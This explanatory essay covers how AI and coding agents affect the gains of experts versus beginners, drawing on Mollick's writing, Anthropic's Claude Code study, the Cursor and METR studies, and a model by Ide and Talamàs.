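AI can make workers' output more alike while overall inequality rises, according to a theoretical model in Chen and Meng's *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (2026). The model assumes that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output on a task. The gap between workers stays the same in points, as in Mollick's escalator, but shrinks relative to their average output, and employers in the model then pay less extra for skill. More of the value goes to things AI can't copy, such as a company's private data, computing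 power and distribution networks. Because a small number of firms own most of these, overall inequality can rise. It can also fall, for example if AI is a cheap product that any firm can buy. The data needed to test the theory do not yet exist at scale.

How AI affects the pay for a skill also depends on which part of the job it takes over. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT economist David Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing with accounting. Ride-hailing apps made drivers' expertise unnecessary, though people still do the driving. In accounting, technology took over supporting tasks, and the expertise is still needed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages can fall when technology lets more people do expert work, and can rise when it takes over the simpler tasks and increases demand for specialists.

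Beginners could gain the most from AI on each task and still have more trouble finding a job. AI may do the tasks that firms used to hire beginners for, and a firm may then prefer a few experienced people with AI.

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from US payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The change showed up mostly in the number of jobs and much less in pay. On seniority, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found in 2025 that junior employment fell at US firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment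 did not fall in the same way. (The summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues seems to merge these two studies into a single 13% drop in junior hiring at adopting firms.)

Economists disagree about whether AI caused this. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, so a slump in that industry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. In March 2026, Autor still described the conclusions about AI and job displacement as "controversial".

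## How Mollick changed his view as agents arrived

### What he said about expertise in 2024

In 2024, when most people knew AI only as a chatbot, Mollick was already arguing that expertise makes AI more useful. In the TIME interview that April, he cited an early estimate from the Kenya experiment that the best business owners made 20% more profit with AI advice. He advised young people to build "a sharp edge to their expertise" and use AI to fill the gaps around it.

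He gave his reasons in *Latent Expertise*, a newsletter post from the same year. Experts can quickly tell whether work in their field is good, and they know what to ask for. When a simple prompt produced an AI tutor that threw information at students, Mollick saw the problem at once because he knows how good tutors work, and he fixed it with better instructions. Trial and error is expensive in a research lab, but experts can try AI at little extra cost on tasks they already do all day. Mollick took this point from Eric von Hippel, one of his PhD advisers.

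The same post has an example of an expert helping others catch up. Dan Shapiro, who cofounded the laser-tool company Glowforge, is very good at writing job descriptions and put what he knows into a prompt many pages long. Mollick, who is not an expert at this, pasted a dull job description under the prompt and got a much better one back. If experts share prompts like this, their knowledge could help beginners most.

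In *15 Times to use AI, and 5 Not to* (December 2024), Mollick wrote that AI is often most useful where people know enough to spot its mistakes. But he also recommended it for filling gaps in skill, as for entrepreneurs who have to work far outside their expertise and could not act at all without a "good-enough partner".

### From filling gaps to directing agents

In November 2025, after trying Google's Gemini 3, Mollick wrote that the human role was changing from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was still interested in leveling. That same month, he shared a paper on Bluesky about students who are the first in their family to go to college and don't know many of the unwritten rules for success there (Mollick, 2025). In the paper, guidance from a language model closed much of the gap.

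In *Management as AI superpower*, a post of 27 January 2026, Mollick argued that expertise matters when people work with agents. He had asked a class, mostly executive MBA students, to create a startup in four days. Few had coded before, but most used coding agents to build prototypes with a working core feature. Mollick estimated that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester. He credited their experience in defining tasks and recognizing when a financial model or medical report was wrong.

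He also gave a rule for when to delegate. Let B be the hours a task takes by hand, p the chance that the AI's work is good enough, and t the hours spent on prompting, waiting and checking. Someone who tries the AI once and does the task by hand if it fails spends t + (1 − p)B hours on average, saving pB − t. Mollick applied this to tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI test. Experts took seven hours on average to do these tasks, and the best AI tied or beat them 72% of the time. He put the average saving at three hours, which implies t was about two hours.

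Mollick argued that experts are more likely to succeed with AI and spend less time on each attempt. But experts are also faster without AI, so they have less time to save. Suppose a beginner would need 20 hours to do the same task without AI, has a 40% chance of success with it, and spends three hours on the attempt. The beginner saves five hours on average, compared with three for the expert. The beginner only gets this saving if they can tell when the AI has failed, and expertise may matter most for making that judgment.

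By April 2026, Mollick thought that research on AI at work had fallen behind. In a social media post reported by the news site gentic.news on 16 April, he called the rise of practical agents a "genuine discontinuity in AI ability" and said that researchers had been starting to understand the effects of chatbots but had "no real data on agents". The article presents this as invalidating the earlier studies, but Mollick does not go that far in the quoted passages, since a study can be right about chatbots and still not apply to agents.

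Mollick stated the new view most clearly on 30 June 2026, in *The twilight of the chatbots*. He wrote that non-experts had used chatbots to fill in gaps, and that experts were now using agents to get work done. He pointed to OpenAI, where a quarter of the staff ran at least four agents at once at some point each week, and legal and HR staff had taken up agents nearly as fast as programmers. For the claim about expertise, he relied on a study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

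In *The Overhang*, on 18 September, Mollick named four personal advantages that matter when working with AI: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. Deep knowledge lets an experienced accountant glance at a spreadsheet and know something is wrong. Mollick argued that only experts can learn the true shape of the jagged frontier, and only within their own field. Wide knowledge means knowing a little about many fields. AI has learned a vast range of methods but tends not to use them unless asked, and people can't ask for a method they don't know exists.

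On 30 November, in *The Organizational AI Gap*, he wrote that executives kept telling him the same story. In almost every company that had adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people had become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year earlier. This sounds like the kingmaker pattern, in which a few people gain enormously. But the figures come from conversations, and the executives may have remembered the most spectacular cases. The figures also don't show how much of the gain came from domain expertise, skill with AI, or having a project that happened to suit agents.

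Mollick did not withdraw the 2023 claim in any of these statements. The June post doesn't mention it, but by contrasting non-experts using chatbots with experts using agents, he in effect limits leveling to chatbots. He had been making the case for expertise since 2024, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

Mollick's own examples don't divide so neatly into experts and beginners, because the same person can be both within one project. The MBA students knew their fields but were beginners at programming, which agents did for them. In *The Overhang*, Mollick described getting an animated trailer for his book without making a single production decision or knowing quite how the AI did it. He judged the result as an expert on the book, while the agent supplied the filmmaking skills he lacked.

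### The study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating ignores job titles, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when the script breaks one.

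Anthropic also used the model to assess whether users had achieved their goals. To count a session as a "verified success", it also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers then compared sessions of the same kind, subject and month, with similar estimated value, and controlled for whether the user worked in software.

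| | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" means evidence that something had gone wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Anthropic estimated that experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices', so the experts' problems were probably harder, yet they recovered more often.

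Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, such as editing a file or running a command, and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference seems to come from the tasks and the users' circumstances. After the researchers allowed for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model used, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output. More output is not always better, since someone has to check it.

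Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group.

### Succeeding more and gaining more

Mollick concluded from this study that experts get both better work and more work out of AI. The data support that as a description of who succeeds with the agent, but they can't show who gains most from it because the study had no sessions without AI for comparison.

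Suppose that with AI, experts reach verified success in 33% of sessions and novices in 15%, and that without it they would have completed 25% and 1% of the same tasks, respectively. AI then adds 8 percentage points for experts and 14 for novices, so it acts as a leveler. But the study is also consistent with experts completing only 5% without AI, in which case AI adds 28 points for them, twice as much as for novices.

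It also gives little support to the idea that people need deep expertise. The gap between novices and intermediates accounts for at least 13 of the 18 points between the lowest and highest success rates. Anthropic concludes that people with a working grasp of the subject get most of the benefit. Someone might have that after a few months in a field.

The near-equal results across occupations look like another kind of leveling. Many lawyers and managers could not have written these programs by hand, so an agent that brings them within five points of software workers may have given them the larger gain. Part of this could be selection, since people outside software choose what to attempt and may pick easier projects. Still, the results don't fit easily with the idea that agents simply favor people who were already good at the work. Programming skill seems to have lost much of its advantage,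 more than knowledge of the problem has.

The ratings are a further weakness because the same model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well can make its user look expert. When Claude makes few mistakes and the user has nothing to clear up, the instructions may seem more precise than they were. Experts may also run more tests and save their work more often, which would raise their rate of verified success even if their results were no better. That could help explain why experts have about twice the novices' rate of verified success but are much closer on partial success. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records of the sessions and against a stronger model's ratings, which matched on most sessions, but neither check rules out an error shared by both ratings.

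Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits from the message that agents reward expertise instead of replacing it. It disclosed the main limits, including that it could not see whether anyone later used the code. It left out automated use, where no person steers the agent from prompt to prompt and the user's expertise might matter less.

### Coding agents with a comparison group

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, made a better comparison in his study of Cursor, a popular code editor that added an agent in 2024. He compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with 8 that did not. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, after the agent became the default way to generate code, the organizations using Cursor merged 39% more code changes per week than expected from the comparison, and did not have to undo significantly more of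 them. Mollick shared this result on 13 November 2025 and called it "pretty eye-opening".

Experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. An extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for plans or explanations before asking for code (LeadDev, 2025). Plushcap's summary, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, suggests that senior developers may be better at evaluating and managing the agent's changes.

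This fits Mollick's account of expertise, but the 39% gain is for whole organizations, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure a gain. Senior developers may accept more code because their better instructions produced better code, or because the agent wrote something they could easily have written themselves. The comparison group also had only eight organizations, so unusual events at a few of them could have affected the main estimate.

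The best-known evidence against gains for experts comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

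These developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and they lost time writing prompts and checking the results. In Mollick's rule, B was small but t was not. So deep knowledge does not guarantee a gain from AI. But the trial had no beginners to compare them with, and it tested tools from early 2025.

METR (2026) later estimated that AI made ten of the original developers 18% faster and 47 new ones 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It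 thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

Mollick's claim about agents is hard to test because an experiment needs people who work without AI, and those who expect to gain most from agents are the least willing to do that.

### Why agents might favor people who know more

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs offer a reason why the move from chatbots to agents could reverse who gains. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, they model an economy where some people can solve harder problems than others. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. In the model, AI that can only help human workers benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that can also do the work itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and leads to higher total output.

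An example with invented numbers shows why. Problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100. A beginner can solve those rated up to 20, an expert those up to 90, and an AI those up to 60. Each person has time to attempt 100 problems a month, so alone the beginner solves 20 and the expert 90. If the AI can only assist, the beginner solves 60 with its help and the expert still solves 90, so the gap between them falls from 70 to 30.

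Now let the AI work by itself. It attempts 2,500 problems, solves 1,500 and leaves the hardest 1,000. If dealing with a leftover problem takes the expert a tenth as long as starting one from scratch, the expert can go through all 1,000 in a month and solve 750 of them. The expert now adds 750 solutions instead of 90. The beginner can't solve any of the leftovers and has to compete with the AI for the rest. (The full model also includes wages and the help that experts gave beginners before AI.)

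This is close to Mollick's October 2026 description of a "conjurer", a person who assigns work to agents and evaluates the results. It also fits *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), which found that greater exposure to agents predicts fewer job postings at US firms, mainly for non-senior jobs.

The example assumes that the AI can identify which problems it has failed to solve, but real agents often give wrong answers that look right. If the expert has to check every answer, and each takes the same amount of time, a month is enough for only 1,000 of the AI's attempts. The expert can fix 300 of the 400 failures among them, which is still far more than 90 but less than half of 750. The jagged frontier also means that an agent can fail at something easy that a beginner would have caught.

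The expert's advantage also depends on knowing more than the AI. If the AI could solve problems up to 95, an expert who stops at 90 would have nothing to add, however many agents were running. Anthropic suggests watching for this in its own data. If expertise starts to matter less for success with Claude Code, the models may be starting to supply the judgment users now bring.
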